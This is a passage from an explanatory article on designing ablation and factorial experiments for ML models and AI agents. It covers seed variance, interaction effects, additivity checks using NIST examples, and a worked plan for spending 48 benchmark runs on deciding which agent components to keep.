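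But each of those two models came from a single training run. Santillana started a second run of the narrow model with a new seed, and that run stopped 40% of the way through. The table compares all three runs at that point.

| Training data | Seed | Questions answered without a tool call |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 42 | 38.9% |
| Narrow | 43 | 56.9% |
| Diverse | 42 | 55.6% |

Changing the seed made a difference of 18.1 points, slightly more than changing the data did (16.7). The p-value had measured whether the result would hold for other questions put to the same two models, not whether two newly trained models would differ in the same way. Santillana now rightly treats the benefit of diverse data for this behaviour as a hypothesis. The extra run was incomplete, and one more seed can't rule the benefit out.

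The experiment had included a repeat from the start, but in a different cell, the one with diverse data and the high learning rate. Two seeds there scored 51.4% and 50.0%, which suggested very little chance variation. The cell with narrow data and the low learning rate varied far more. A researcher who can run only a few repeats should therefore put some of them in the cells that produce the main result.

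### Checks that help in any system

A good way to test a claim about how effects combine is to predict the result of a configuration that nobody has run, and then run it. Predictions from Sengupta's single and pairwise effects were wrong for the plain model with only the gate added, which strongly suggests that an interaction among three or more components matters.

*Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* used the same check on an agent with four optional parts: document search, a checking tool, an automatic final check and a memory file. The researchers ran eight of the 16 combinations three times each and scored from 0 to 1 how closely the agent's files matched correct ones. They then added the combination with every part except search, which they describe as the best according to the main effects.

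The main effects predict 0.923 for that combination, and it scored 0.911, with a standard deviation of 0.018 across its three runs. The difference is within chance, so the result is consistent with additivity. The checking tool and memory without the final check scored higher, at 0.921. The published main effects also predict a higher score without the final check, because its effect was slightly negative (−0.008). Search was the only part with a clear effect on these tasks, and it lowered the score by 0.037.

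NIST describes a more demanding version of the check. Students tested 16 combinations of five settings on a tabletop catapult and made four more runs at middle settings. They fitted a model to the distances, used it to choose settings for throws of 30, 60 and 90 inches, and made five new throws at each target. They hit all three targets, though not with every throw.

The middle settings also showed that distance did not rise in a straight line with each setting. The ball travelled 66.5 inches on average there, compared with 55.3 over the 16 combinations of extreme settings. If the relationship were a straight line, the two averages should have been about equal. An experiment with only high and low settings can't reveal such a curve. Graded changes to a learning rate or a memory limit can reveal one, as did the doses that Ahmad and colleagues gave to neurons in a language model.

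The catapult experiment also shows that the choice of measurement scale can create an interaction. When the students modelled distance in inches, they had to include an interaction between the number of rubber bands and the arm length, and the model predicted an impossible −11 inches for a throw that went 8 inches. When they modelled the logarithm of distance instead, the five main effects were enough.

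Retuning takes more compute. Trying three learning rates for each of Sengupta's 16 combinations would have raised the number of runs per seed from 16 to 48. Retuning only the best few candidates and the baseline, with equal effort for each, would take fewer runs but could miss a combination that looked bad only because its settings were wrong.

Stating the baseline requires no extra experiments. For the two substitutes that each score 8 alone and 10 together, statistical software can report "the effect of A" as either 8 or 5. If the analyst includes an interaction and codes absent and present as 0 and 1, the software reports A's effect in the bare system, which is 8. If the codes are −½ and +½, it reports A's average effect with and without B, which is 5. Gelman accepts either definition as long as the researcher makes clear which one applies.

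### When one component at a time is enough

Critics sometimes underrate single-factor tests. Engineers often find that a few factors account for most of the variation and that interactions are smaller than main effects. NIST's advice on screening many factors rests on this assumption. In Sengupta's results, for example, the experts mattered far more than any interaction, so a team that had tested only the experts would have made the right decision about them.

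Many questions are also local. An engineer deciding whether to delete one component from a deployed agent needs to compare two systems, the agent with the component and the agent without it. If the budget allows 4n runs, splitting them evenly between the two gives a standard error of σ/√n for the difference. A two-by-two experiment uses half its runs on agents that lack some second component, which nobody plans to remove. Only the other 2n runs compare the engineer's two systems, so the standard error is √2 times as large.

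A grinding experiment in the NIST handbook shows that fixing one factor can leave no significant interactions among the rest. Five factors affected the strength of a ceramic, and several of them interacted. Among pieces ground lengthwise, however, only the grit of the wheel and the batch of material mattered, and no interaction was significant. The other effects and the interactions came from pieces ground crosswise. Lengthwise grinding produced the strongest ceramic, so a manufacturer already committed to that direction could have tested one factor at a time without being misled.

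Single tests also work better in sequence than side by side. A team can try one change, keep it if it helps, and test the next change on the improved system. If A and B each gain 1 point alone but 10 together, adding A gains 1 point and then adding B gains 9, so the team keeps both without estimating their interaction. This fails when each change hurts without the other, as a new optimiser can before anyone retunes its learning rate. It can also fail when noise is large compared with the gains, because the team may reject a good first change.

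Testing components one at a time is hardest to justify when there is a specific reason to expect them to overlap or depend on each other. For example, two components may guard against the same failure, or a new training method's results may depend on settings that were chosen for the old one. Inside a model, some attention heads can take over when others are removed. Conditional co-ablation is useful for finding these backups because it removes known heads and looks for others that become more important.

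### Dividing a budget of 48 runs

Suppose a team has an agent with five components: search, memory, summarising, self-checking and planning. It can afford 48 runs of its benchmark. Each component costs money to operate, so the team will drop any that is worth less than 2 percentage points. It could proceed as follows:

1. Write down the decision, the scale and the baseline. Here they are which components to keep, the share of tasks completed, and the full agent.
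2. Measure chance variation by running the full agent and the bare one four times each (8 runs).
3. If only one component is in question, spend the remaining runs on the agent with and without it, and stop there.
4. Otherwise, run the 16 combinations that Sengupta's rule selects, with two seeds each (32 runs).
5. Use the results to predict the bare agent's score, which the 16 combinations don't include, and compare the prediction with step 2.
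6. Choose a candidate and test it with new seeds (8 runs).

If step 2 gives a standard deviation of 2 points, the 32 runs in step 4 will estimate main effects with a standard error of 0.7 points and interactions with a standard error of 1.4. This gives an 80% chance of detecting a main effect of 2 points or an interaction of 4, before any correction for testing many effects.

Suppose the main effects are 8 points for search, 4 each for memory and summarising, 3 for self-checking and 0.5 for planning. Memory and summarising have an interaction of −6, and the other interactions are negligible. Each of these two therefore adds 7 points without the other but only 1 point with it, so the agent needs only one of them. If memory is more expensive, the candidate agent has search, summarising and self-checking.

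With an overall average of 50%, these effects predict 38.8% for the bare agent. If its four runs had averaged 39.9%, the prediction would have passed. An error of much more than 3 points would have suggested an interaction among three or more components, and the team should then have used its last runs to look for it.

The effects also predict that the candidate will score 1.5 points less than the full agent. Suppose the candidate's eight new runs average 56.7% and the full agent's four runs in step 2 averaged 58.1%. The loss is 1.4 points, with a 95% interval from a gain of 1.0 to a loss of 3.8. Memory and planning would have to add 4 points together to justify keeping them, and even a 3.8-point loss is below that threshold, so the team can drop both.

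Had the team used all 48 runs on remove-one tests, with eight runs for each of six configurations, it would have measured about 1 point for memory, 1 for summarising and 0.5 for planning. All three fall below the threshold, but deleting them together would have lowered the score by 8.5 points instead of the expected 2.5. A team with far fewer runs could still avoid this by deleting only memory, then retesting summarising before deleting it too. With memory gone, summarising would be worth 7 points.
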